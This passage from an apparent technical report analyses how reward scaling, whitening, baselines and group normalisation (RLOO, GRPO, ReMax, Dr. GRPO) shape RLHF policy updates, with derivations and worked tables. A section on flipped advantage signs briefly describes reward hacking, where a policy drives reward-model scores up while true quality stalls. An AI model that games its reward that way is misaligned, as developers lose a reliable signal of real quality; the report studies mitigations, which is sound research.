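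The limit on value predictions mostly affects speed. Once a prediction has moved 0.2 towards its target, the clipped value loss stops pushing it any further until the next batch. A network that starts at 0 and needs to predict 4.5 would take roughly 23 batches to get there, or 12 if the developer halved the rewards. (The limit is a soft one, because updates for other tokens can carry a prediction past it.)

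Gradient clipping can make the policy update depend on the scale of the rewards even when advantage normalisation has removed that scale from the policy loss. An older PPO trainer from Hugging Face adds the policy loss to the value loss and clips the combined gradient to a maximum length. Suppose that maximum is 1, and the two gradients are at right angles and each have length 0.5. Their combined length is 0.71, so the code does not change them. If larger rewards make the value gradient four times as long, the combined length is 2.06. The code then divides both gradients by 2.06, which reduces the length of the policy gradient from 0.5 to 0.24.

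The optimiser cancels some of these differences. Adam, the usual choice, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, plus a small constant $\varepsilon$. Multiplying all the gradients by $w$ therefore has the same effect as dividing $\varepsilon$ by $w$, which makes no difference when $\varepsilon$ is negligible, but it isn't always negligible. Huang and colleagues compared PyTorch's Adam with TensorFlow's, which gives $\varepsilon$ more weight early in training. After two epochs on the same data, the policy had moved about six times as far with PyTorch's version, measured by approximate KL divergence. They were not studying reward scale, but their result suggests that reward scale could affect early updates in systems that don't normalise advantages.

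### Statistics that change during training

So far $w$ and $b$ have been constants. Whitening recomputes them for every batch or minibatch, so the value network has to predict rewards in units that keep changing. Liu acknowledges this problem and suggests that large batches solve it, because their statistics are close to the population's.

Large batches do reduce chance variation, but the population itself changes as the policy learns. With batch-by-batch reward normalisation, this alters the objective. Dividing the scores in batch $k$ by their standard deviation $\sigma_k$ while keeping $\beta$ fixed gives the same balance as leaving the scores alone and using a coefficient of

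$$\beta_k = \beta\,\sigma_k.$$

In the earlier example, where the spread fell from 1 to 0.25, the penalty would lose three quarters of its strength. Without normalisation, a developer could reproduce this only by lowering $\beta$ on the same schedule. Methods such as GRPO divide by each prompt's own spread, so no single $\beta$ can compensate, even within one batch.

### Whitening that restores the mean

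Rearranging OpenAI's whitening formula, with $m$ and $s$ again the mean and standard deviation of the token rewards, gives

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{r_t-m}{s}+m = \frac{r_t}{s} + b, \qquad b = m\Big(1-\frac{1}{s}\Big).$$

Every token receives the constant $b$, so a response of $n$ tokens receives $nb$ in total. When lengths vary, whitening therefore changes which responses get the highest total reward.

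The size of this effect follows from the published formula, although the calculation below is a derivation and not an experimental result. Take a response of 50 tokens with a final score of 4.5, a value that appears in one of Huang and colleagues' examples. Set the KL penalty to zero, so that the other 49 rewards are 0, and assume that the whole batch looks like this. Then

$$m = \frac{4.5}{50} = 0.09, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{4.5^2}{50}-0.09^2} = 0.63, \qquad b \approx -0.053.$$

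The next table compares this with two other ways of rescaling the same rewards.

| Treatment | Each of the first 49 tokens | Last token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Divide by $s$ only | 0 | 7.14 | 7.14 |
| Whiten and restore the mean | −0.053 | 7.09 | 4.50 |
| Whiten without restoring the mean | −0.143 | 7.00 | 0 |

Restoring the mean keeps the batch's total reward the same but redistributes it between responses of different lengths. In a large batch with these statistics, a 25-token response with a score of 4.5 would have a total of 5.82, and a 75-token response with the same score would have 3.18. In the units of the original score, each extra token lowers the total by $m(1-s)$, or about 0.033 points. Thirty extra tokens lower it by about one point, which is more than half a standard deviation of the scores from any of Huang and colleagues' reward models. Whitening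 without restoring the mean lowers the total by 0.09 points per token, while plain division adds no length penalty.

Huang and colleagues' walk-through is inconsistent about which version OpenAI used. According to the text, `shift_mean=True` adds the mean back, but in the printed code `shift_mean=False` does, and that is the setting used for rewards. In this example, a programmer who followed the text would make the penalty per token almost three times as large.

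Liu notices that the total added to the remaining rewards depends on how many tokens are left, and expects the value network to learn roughly how many there will be. But the network can only subtract the expected number. Even if it predicts perfectly, the advantage becomes

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{A_t}{s} + b\,(n_t-\hat n_t),$$

where $n_t$ is the number of tokens actually remaining and $\hat n_t$ is the expected number. If $b$ is negative, a response that ends sooner than expected gets a bonus. The redundancy argument does hold when every response has the same length, because $n_t$ then equals $\hat n_t$.

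The sign of $b$ depends on the zero point of the scores. If all the responses in the example scored −4.5 instead, $m$ would be −0.09, $b$ would be +0.053, and longer responses would gain. On the Reddit post discussed earlier, the supervised model's summary scored below zero and the PPO policy's scored above it. If those scores were typical, whitening would first encourage longer summaries and later shorter ones. Shifting all the scores by a constant, which is otherwise harmless, would move the point at which the incentive reverses. (For 50-token responses with equal scores, $s$ is below 1 as long as the score is between −7.1 and 7.1. Outside that range, the signs are the other way round.)

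An untrained value network can increase the constant's effect. If the network predicts 0 everywhere and $\lambda$ is 0.95, the final score contributes 0.58 to the first token's advantage after whitening and the constants contribute −0.98, for a total of −0.40. Without whitening, the advantage would be +0.36. The constants therefore outweigh the score for early tokens. The first token's final advantage need not be negative, though, because advantage normalisation then subtracts the batch mean.

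### Masks and padding

Whether this constant affects the policy depends on how the code handles padding, the filler tokens that make all sequences in a batch the same length. OpenAI's 2019 function has no mask to exclude padding. In the style tasks, though, the policy always generated 24 tokens, so every response received $24b$ and the constant could not favour shorter responses.

The older Hugging Face trainer pads responses of varying length, sets the rewards on padding to zero, and computes $m$ and $s$ from real response tokens only. It then applies the whitening formula to every position, which turns each zero on the padding into $b$, and doesn't reset those values to zero. Because the code computes advantages backwards from the end of the padded sequence, these constants enter the advantages of the response tokens.

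This leak partly cancels the effect of length. With $\lambda=1$ and padding on the right, the number of constants after a given token is the same wherever the response ends, so an extra token costs nothing. With a lower $\lambda$ and a value network that has learned the new rewards, one more token changes the total by

$$b\,(1-\lambda^p),$$

where $p$ is the number of padding positions after the response. At $\lambda=0.95$ that is 40% of $b$ with 10 padding positions and 92% with 50. The trainer also accepts padding on the left, in which case nothing follows the response and an extra token has the full effect. Two runs with identical settings could therefore differ in their incentive for length because of the side on which the tokeniser adds padding, or because one batch happened to contain a very long sequence.

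The corresponding function in verl skips masked positions when it computes advantages, so constants in the padding rewards cannot affect the response. If verl's token rewards contained such a constant, each response would receive it once for each of its own tokens.

Huang and colleagues trained on summaries of varying length. They print the whitening function without a mask and don't describe how this step treats padding. They found that whitening made summaries shorter, as a negative $b$ would, but did not investigate the cause. No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of $b$. An experiment could do this by comparing mean-restoring whitening with plain division by $s$, while recording $b$ and the average length in every batch. If $b$ is responsible, plain division should remove the shortening, and responses should tend to grow in any phase of training when $b$ is positive.

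## Does the choice of baseline change what the model learns?

A baseline doesn't change the average update as long as it doesn't depend on the response being scored. But training takes a limited number of noisy steps, and the baseline affects how noisy they are and how an unlucky sample changes the policy. It also determines whether the arbitrary zero point of each prompt's scores affects the policy.

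### Why a baseline adds no bias

Treat a whole response $y$ as one choice and subtract a baseline $b$ from its reward. On average, this changes the gradient by $-b$ times

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

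The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 for any policy weights, so making one response more likely makes others less likely, and an equal push on every response cancels out. Weaver and Tao (2013) give this proof in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in 2001, and credit the result to Ronald Williams. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) apply the same identity to the KL penalty. The penalty depends on the policy's weights, which would normally add another term to the gradient, but that term also averages to zero.

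The proof takes $b$ outside the average over responses, so $b$ must have the same value whichever response the policy samples. A baseline can depend on the prompt, on earlier batches or on other responses to the same prompt. If each token has its own advantage, the baseline can also use the text so far. It can use any further information that is independent of the next token given the text so far, a sufficient condition stated in *Le Critique* (2026).

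The result covers only the first gradient step that PPO takes on each batch. In later steps, PPO's limit on probability ratios drops some tokens from the update. The baseline affects which tokens are dropped, because it helps determine the sign of each token's advantage, so its contributions to the update no longer cancel exactly.

### The baseline with the least noise

The gradient estimate from one response is $(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Its average doesn't depend on $b$, so minimising its variance means minimising its average squared length. Korbak and colleagues set the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero and obtain

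$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\big]}.$$

The baseline that minimises gradient variance is an average reward weighted by the squared length of each response's gradient. It equals the ordinary mean reward if rewards are uncorrelated with squared gradient length. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calls a prompt's expected reward the optimal baseline without stating this condition.

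The optimal baseline can differ greatly from the mean reward when one response is much more likely than the others. Weaver and Tao describe a result of Peter Dayan's for a choice between two responses, in which the optimal baseline weights each response's reward by the *other* response's probability. Suppose a policy chooses a good response, with reward 1, 90% of the time and a poor one, with reward 0, 10% of the time. The mean reward is 0.9, but the optimal baseline is 0.1. The table shows how each baseline changes the log-odds of the good response when those log-odds are the policy's only adjustable parameter. A positive number means the good response becomes more likely.

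| Baseline | Update if the policy samples the good response | Update if it samples the poor response | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0.17 | −0.63 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0 (none) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 (optimal) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 (mean reward) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Here, using the mean reward as the baseline is noisier than using no baseline, but only because the zero point of the rewards happens to be convenient. If the rewards were 6 and 5, which express the same preference, the standard deviation would be 1.53 without a baseline and still 0.24 with the mean reward.

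A language model has far more than two possible responses, and computing a gradient length for each one takes a lot of compute. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) avoids this computation by assuming that the gradients of different tokens are roughly at right angles and that their lengths follow the same distribution. The squared gradient length of a response is then proportional to its number of tokens, and the optimal baseline becomes an average reward weighted by response length. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) keeps the gradient lengths in the formula and derives a separate optimum for each prompt.

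Weaver and Tao also tested constant baselines in a three-state system. As they raised the discount factor from 0.4 to 0.99, so that later rewards counted for more, the best baseline moved from about 60% of the mean reward to almost 100%. Their theorem is about a process that runs indefinitely, whereas a response in RLHF ends and receives one score. The trend therefore may not favour the mean in RLHF, even though RLHF normally doesn't discount rewards.

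### Equal noise, different behaviour

In the table, baselines of −0.7 and 0.9 produce the same average update and the same standard deviation. But when the policy samples the poor response, a baseline of 0.9 makes that response much less likely, while a baseline of −0.7 makes it *more* likely, so the policy may well sample it again.

*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls this second pattern committal behaviour. In its small test problems, baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance one had the same variance but produced clearly different learning curves. The paper also proves that natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for the way the policy represents probabilities, can converge to a suboptimal policy with the minimum-variance baseline. Some larger baselines guarantee that it finds the best policy. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023)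 proves a similar guarantee for a baseline equal to the expected reward, and suggests that reducing committal behaviour may matter more than reducing variance.

A baseline can change what a policy learns even though it doesn't change the expected gradient. The proofs of this are for simple policies that choose among a few actions, though. RLHF starts from a fine-tuned model, averages each update over hundreds of responses and penalises the policy for moving away from its reference model, all of which should weaken the effect.

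### The baselines in use

| Baseline | What the code subtracts | Extra work | Cancels a prompt's zero point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network | Predicted reward, given the text so far | Training a second network | Once the network has learned it |
| Moving average | Mean reward over earlier updates | Almost none | No |
| Batch mean | Mean reward over the current batch | Almost none | No |
| Greedy response (ReMax) | Score of the response made by always taking the likeliest token | One more response per prompt | Yes |
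| Leave-one-out mean (RLOO) | Mean score of the other responses in the group | Several responses per prompt | Yes |
| Group mean (GRPO) | Mean score of the whole group | Several responses per prompt | Yes |
| Reference responses | Mean score of the starting model's responses to the prompt | One round of sampling before training | Yes |

A value network is just a baseline when $\lambda=1$. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, explain that with a lower $\lambda$, the network's predictions also replace part of the future reward. Those later predictions depend on the token the policy just wrote, so the proof that a baseline adds no bias doesn't apply to them. For example, suppose the network's prediction is 1 too high for every response that begins with a certain word. At $\lambda=0.95$, starting a 50-token response with that word earns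 an undeserved advantage of $1-0.95^{49}$, or 0.92, compared with zero at $\lambda=1$.

A moving average lags behind an improving policy, and it can also include the reward it is subtracted from. Weaver and Tao's version averages all rewards so far, including the newest, so the first reward equals its own baseline and gets an advantage of zero. This overlap soon becomes negligible as more rewards are averaged. It is also negligible for the mean of a large batch. With 512 responses, each reward has a weight of only 0.2% in its own baseline.

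ReMax uses the greedy response's reward as its baseline, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased because the greedy response doesn't depend on the sampled one. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the formula. If the greedy response scores higher than most samples, most samples get a negative advantage. Because the baseline is a single score, a reward-model error on the greedy response also shifts every advantage for that prompt.

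*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) samples several responses per prompt from the supervised model before PPO begins and uses their scores as a reference point. The supervised model doesn't change, so the code needs to score these responses only once. As the policy improves, more of its responses score above the reference point. Because the method uses PPO, a value network can learn to subtract the difference.

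### One group, several baselines

Suppose four responses to the same prompt score 1, 2, 2.5 and 4.5. The group mean is 2.5. The leave-one-out baseline is 3 for the first response (the mean of 2, 2.5 and 4.5), 2.67 for the second, 2.5 for the third and 1.83 for the fourth. For the other rows of the next table, suppose also that the greedy response scores 3, the reference responses average 1.5, and the batch mean is 0 because the other prompts have lower scores. For the length-weighted mean, suppose the highest-scoring response is three times as long as each of the others.

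| Baseline | Response scoring 1 | Response scoring 2 | Response scoring 2.5 | Response scoring 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean, 2.5 | −1.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Leave-one-out mean | −2.00 | −0.67 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Greedy response, 3 | −2.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| Length-weighted mean, 3.17 | −2.17 | −1.17 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| Reference responses, 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Batch mean, 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 |

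The first two rows differ by the factor of 4/3 that Lambert gives for groups of four. It arises because, in a group of $G$ responses with mean $\bar r$, the other scores add up to $G\bar r - r_i$, so

$$r_i - \frac{G\bar r - r_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

The leave-one-out baseline adds no bias because it uses only the other responses, which are independent of response $i$. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) credits it to Kool and colleagues (2019), and *Back to Basics* (2024) is the paper usually cited for its use in RLHF. The group mean includes the response's own score, which shrinks the expected gradient to $(G-1)/G$ of its true size but doesn't change its direction. Papers disagree only about whether this constant factor counts as bias. *ViRA* (2026) calls both estimators unbiased, while *Le Critique* says that the group mean has a bias but that it is "not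 too problematic".

The factor is 2 for groups of two, 1.33 for groups of four, 1.14 for groups of eight and 1.02 for groups of 64. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, tells readers to expect a run with RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind". Even that may overstate the difference if every group has the same size, because changing the learning rate would have the same effect. The factor does matter if the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss. With groups of four, switching from the leave-one-out mean to the group mean then shifts the balance between reward and KL penalty as much as raising the KL coefficient by a third. The factor also matters if group sizes vary, because the group mean then gives smaller groups less weight. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* proves that GRPO's next step, dividing by the group's standard deviation, removes the factor.

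An error in a formula can matter more than the choice between these two estimators. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, writes GRPO's group mean as a sum, without dividing by the number of responses. Code that implemented the formula as printed would subtract 10 from each of the four scores and make every response less likely.

Estimating a baseline from a few responses also adds noise. *Look Back* (2026) compares RLOO with a method that somehow knows the prompt's exact expected reward. In this report's notation, the difference between the covariances of the two gradient estimates is

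$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)\,S + g g^{\top}}{G(G-1)},$$

where $g$ is the expected gradient and $S$ is the covariance of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. If $g$ is small and rewards are unrelated to gradient length, RLOO's variance is higher by a fraction of about $1/(G-1)$. That is 33% for groups of four and 14% for groups of eight.

The mean of $G-1$ scores has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{G-1}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of scores for that prompt. As a rough standard, a value network used purely as a baseline is less noisy than a group of four if it predicts the prompt's expected reward to within about 0.58$\sigma$, and less noisy than a group of eight if it predicts it to within about 0.38$\sigma$.

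### Offsets that differ between prompts

Human comparisons of responses to the same prompt don't determine the reward's zero point for that prompt. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, therefore call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an offset $\delta(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. They argue that a training algorithm should make the same updates with either function.

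Adding $\delta(x)$ to both the reward and the baseline leaves the advantage unchanged. This happens with every baseline computed from the scores of responses to the same prompt, whether those are the group's responses, the greedy response or the reference model's responses. In the example, adding 10 to all the scores for the prompt would also add 10 to the first four baselines in the table, and to the fifth if the code rescored the reference responses. The batch mean would rise by much less, because it averages over many prompts.

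An offset that remains after subtracting the baseline doesn't bias the gradient, because it is the same for every response to the prompt and so, by the proof above, its average effect is zero. But it does add noise. If average scores vary between prompts as much as scores vary within a prompt, a batch-mean baseline roughly doubles the variance of the advantages compared with subtracting each prompt's exact mean. The offset can also make whichever response is sampled more likely, as in the last row of the table, which is the condition for committal behaviour.

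PPO can cancel the offset only through its value network. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a one-token response. If the scores rise by $\delta(x)$, the advantage $r-V(x)$ stays the same only if the network's prediction also rises by $\delta(x)$. But a network that starts with the same weights makes the same prediction with or without the offset, so the first updates differ. Wu and colleagues state as a theorem that PPO is not invariant to these offsets "given the same initialization of V", whereas direct preference optimisation and their own method, P3O, are invariant.

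The theorem covers individual updates and does not prove that PPO ends with a different policy. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is the same for both reward functions. The condition on initialisation also matters in practice. If the value network starts as a copy of the reward model, as in OpenAI's 2020 system, changing the reward model's offsets would also change the value network's first predictions, though it is unclear how much of the offset this would cancel.

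P3O samples two responses per prompt and uses the difference between their scores, which is RLOO's leave-one-out advantage in a group of two. Its gradient is identical to RLOO's before the two methods apply probability ratios and clipping. Wu and colleagues report that P3O beat PPO in comparisons judged by GPT-4, but P3O and PPO also differ in how they clip updates and assign credit to tokens, so the result does not isolate the effect of offsets.

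Group baselines have a further advantage when developers retrain the reward model during reinforcement learning, as in the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Retraining can shift all rewards up or down by a constant. The same version of the reward model scores the whole group, so subtracting the group's mean reward removes the shift immediately, whereas a value network would have to relearn it.

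### Do scores mean anything across prompts?

Offsets in trained reward models need not be random, even though the loss does not constrain them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this by using reward models to select data. They took 378 prompts, with four responses each, from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. They used each of six open reward models to select the highest-scoring 30% of responses from the whole pool. The selected responses had average helpfulness ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

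The researchers then subtracted from each score the mean score of 12 separately generated responses to the same prompt. Responses to the same prompt kept their ranking, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the two closed models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the drops were 0.10 and 0.22 points. The prompt averages therefore contained information about quality.

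The reward models trained on pairwise preferences lost more (0.15 to 0.33 points) than those trained on ratings (0.07 to 0.15), which is surprising because only the pairwise loss leaves the offset free. This may be because a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so features that separate good from bad responses to the same prompt also raise or lower the rewards for all responses to that prompt. The reward models also differed in base model and training data, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

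Small reward models were also trained directly on ratings. At 1.7 billion parameters, a model that learned each prompt's average rating selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by a model that learned only the differences within prompts. But it was slightly worse at ranking responses to the same prompt, at 75.3% against 76.1%. Someone relying on a benchmark that tests only rankings within prompts would therefore have chosen the wrong model for this task.

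These results don't justify keeping prompt averages in the advantage. Data selection determines which prompts to keep, while a policy update changes the probabilities of responses to a given prompt. The update should not reinforce a mediocre answer to an easy prompt just because the policy answers that prompt better than a harder one. The results matter more for developers who also use reward model scores to filter prompts or apply a fixed threshold, which they should do before subtracting a prompt baseline.

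### When code discards groups with identical rewards

With checkable rewards, the answers in a group are often all correct or all incorrect, which makes every group-mean advantage zero. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, removes these groups in a step it calls dynamic sampling. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls them "silent" groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the advantages in the remaining groups are biased.

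Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. Over all groups, the group mean is $p$ on average. Over the groups with mixed results, its average is

$$\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}.$$

For a hard prompt with $p=0.1$ and groups of eight, the expected group mean is 0.176 when groups with no correct answer are excluded, so the prompt looks easier than it is. Prompts with $p$ above 0.5 look harder than they are. Yang and colleagues conclude that training gives too little weight to correct answers to hard prompts and penalises incorrect answers to easy ones too lightly.

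The next table works out the average advantages for the same hard prompt. The exact advantage is the reward minus $p$.

| Answer | Exact advantage | Leave-one-out, all groups | Leave-one-out, mixed groups | Group mean, mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Incorrect | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.17 |

The value for correct answers, 0.79, is low almost entirely because of the factor $(G-1)/G$, which a leave-one-out baseline removes. Discarding groups mainly changes the penalty for incorrect answers, which nearly doubles. But 48% of the incorrect answers to this prompt are in groups with no correct answer, where they receive no penalty. Averaged over all groups, the leave-one-out advantage of an incorrect answer is still −0.10.

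The same is true of the gradient. If $\hat g$ is the gradient from one group,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = P(\text{mixed})\,\mathbb{E}[\hat g \mid \text{mixed}] + P(\text{identical})\cdot 0.$$

Discarding groups whose terms are exactly zero can't change the direction of the sum. If the code replaces them with groups for freshly drawn prompts, the expected update becomes larger but keeps its direction. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) state this result for GRPO in *Prompts Live on an Arc*. Yang and colleagues also say that their theorem applies only to the mixed groups and that the group mean is unbiased overall.

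The result depends on how the code replaces the missing groups. If it keeps sampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, each prompt's weight is multiplied by $1/P(\text{mixed})$. With groups of eight, that is 1.76 for a prompt with a 10% success rate, about 13 for one with 1% and almost exactly 1 for one with 50%. This shifts weight to very hard and very easy prompts, which changes what the policy learns. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a paper on robot control, reports that at a 10% success rate, the number of attempts needed to get a mixed group is on average 1.76 times the group size for groups of eight and 2.91 times for groups of four.

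Yang and colleagues' remedy was to weight prompts according to their estimated difficulty, which improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. The expected gradient needed no correction, so the improvement may have come from giving certain prompts more weight, which amounts to changing the training objective.

The problem mostly goes away with reward model scores. *Prism-GRPO* notes that continuous scores have no exact ties, so there are no groups to discard. Yang and colleagues extend their theorem to rewards between 0 and 1 when the code discards groups in which no two rewards differ by more than some threshold. Unlike groups with exact ties, these groups have a gradient, so discarding them can change the direction of the expected update. But if the advantages aren't divided by the group's standard deviation, none of them can be larger than the threshold.

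### When an error in the reward flips the sign

So far, we have assumed that the reward is correct, but a reward model makes mistakes, and a group baseline spreads each mistake to the other responses. Suppose the response that scored 4.5 in the earlier example deserved only 1.5. The group mean should then be 1.75 instead of 2.5.

| Response | Advantage with correct scores | Advantage with the error |
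|---|---|---|
| First | −0.75 | −1.50 |
| Second | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0 |
| Fourth, overrated | −0.25 | 2.00 |

The fourth response becomes more likely when it should become less likely. The second response's advantage also has the wrong sign, although its score is correct. A leave-one-out baseline gives the same signs because it only multiplies these advantages by 4/3.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that such flipped signs often cause reward hacking, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the real quality of responses stalls or falls. They measure how easily each sign could flip. A typical reward model computes its score as $w^\top h + c$, where $h$ is a list of features from the network, $w$ holds the weights of the last layer and $c$ is a constant. With a group-mean baseline,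 $c$ cancels, and the advantage of response $i$ is $w^\top(h_i-\bar h)$. The smallest change in $w$ that brings it to zero has length

$$\Delta_i = \frac{|A_i|}{\|h_i-\bar h\|}.$$

Ono and colleagues multiply each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_i$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the error their method guards against. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, an advantage of 2 with a feature distance of 4 has a $\Delta_i$ of 0.5 and shrinks to 1.6. An advantage of −0.5 with a distance of 10 has a $\Delta_i$ of 0.05, so its multiplier is −1 and it becomes +0.5. Because the method doesn't cut negative multipliers off at zero, it reverses the updates for the least certain responses instead of ignoring them.

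Unlike a baseline, these multipliers depend on the sampled response and change the expected gradient by design. When a separate "gold" reward model judged summaries and responses to general instructions, the method usually had a higher win rate than the alternatives. However, the formula accounts only for errors in the last layer. If the features themselves make a bad response look excellent, its advantage can be so large that the method treats the advantage's sign as reliable. The overrated response in the table has the largest advantage in its group and would lose much of its weight only if its features were also far from the group's average.

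## Should rewards be divided by the spread within each prompt?

After subtracting the group mean, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Unlike subtracting a baseline, this division changes the expected update. It changes how much each prompt counts and, with GRPO's form of KL penalty, the policy that training targets. Researchers disagree about whether to keep the division, and most of their experiments use checkable rewards.

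### Two prompts, three divisors

Suppose a batch contains two prompts with four responses each, and the mean reward for each prompt is 3. The responses to prompt A score 2.9, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.1, so their standard deviation is 0.1. The responses to prompt B score 1, 1, 5 and 5, so their standard deviation is 2.0.

| Divisor | Advantages for A | Advantages for B | Size of B's relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|
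| None | ±0.10 | ±2.00 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of the whole batch, 1.42 | ±0.07 | ±1.41 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of each group | ±1.00 | ±1.00 | 1 |

Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives the two prompts equal weight. Dividing every advantage by the same batch-wide number leaves B with 20 times the weight of A.

With a learned reward model, the Bradley-Terry model converts these gaps into predicted preferences. A's gap of 0.2 means people would prefer the better response 55% of the time, and B's gap of 4 means they would prefer it 98% of the time. The majority's margin over the minority is therefore about 10 percentage points for A and 96 for B, so weighting prompts by that margin would give B about ten times the weight of A. Undivided advantages give B twenty times the weight, and dividing within each prompt gives the two prompts equal weight.

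Code can compute the batch-wide standard deviation from the raw scores or from the scores minus their group means. The raw version depends on each prompt's arbitrary zero point. If every score for prompt A were 6 points higher, the standard deviation of the raw scores would be 3.32 instead of 1.42, and all eight advantages would shrink by more than half.

### A different objective

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where GRPO's training would come to rest. They look for policies that the objective gives no reason to change, and ignore the limit on probability ratios. Under the standard KL-penalised objective, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. They call this logarithmic pooling, because it adds the reward to the logarithm of the reference probability. For GRPO, their condition simplifies to

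$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1 - \bar A(y)/\beta},$$

where $\bar A(y)$ is the average normalised advantage of response $y$ when the rest of the group comes from the same policy.

The division accounts for only part of this change. GRPO's estimate of the KL divergence also contributes, because its gradient at a stationary point matches that of the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which turns the exponential into a fraction. Correcting the penalty alone restores the exponential, but with $\bar A(y)$ in place of the reward. Dropping the division alone restores the reward, scaled by $(G-1)/G$. Recovering something like the standard objective requires both changes.

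The effect of the division is clearest in groups of two. Each score differs from the group mean by half the gap between the two scores, and the standard deviation is also half the gap. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1 however large the gap is, so only the order of the scores matters. Code that uses the sample standard deviation, with $G-1$ in the denominator, gives ±0.71 instead.

Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, and the better one has a reference probability of $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and a final probability of $p$. The better answer meets the worse one in a group with probability $1-p$, so $\bar A = 1-p$. Putting this into the condition and solving for $p$ gives

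$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1-\beta+\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+4\beta\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big).$$

The formula no longer contains the scores. The next table shows the results from it, and from Vojnovic and Yun's formula for very large groups, for a better answer with a reference probability of 30% and a $\beta$ of 0.5.

| Objective | Final probability, score gap of 0.2 | Final probability, score gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
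| Standard KL-penalised objective | 39% | 99.9% |
| GRPO, groups of two | 71% | 71% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 90% | 90% |
| GRPO without the division, very large groups | 40% | 92% |

The last row keeps GRPO's unusual penalty but still changes with the gap, so the division is why the first two GRPO rows don't.

With a small $\beta$, the effect can be extreme. Vojnovic and Yun prove that in groups of two, the better answer ends with a probability of at least $1-\beta$, regardless of its probability under the reference model. They give 0.04 as the default $\beta$ in Hugging Face's TRL library. If an answer has a reference probability of 1% and scores 0.02 higher than the alternative, the gap predicts that people would prefer it 50.5% of the time. The standard objective would raise its probability to 1.6%, and GRPO with groups of two would raise it to 96%. These are the probabilities at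 which training would settle. Reaching them could take a long time, because an answer with a probability of 1% rarely turns up in a group of two.

This algebra applies to both learned and checkable rewards. In groups of more than two, the sizes of the gaps between rewards still matter, but only relative to one another.

In very large groups, dividing by the spread effectively gives each prompt its own KL coefficient. In the first example, the coefficient would be $0.1\beta$ for prompt A and $2\beta$ for prompt B. This doesn't happen if the code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before dividing.

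### Easy and hard prompts

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) objects that dividing by the spread gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO, drops both this division and GRPO's division by response length.

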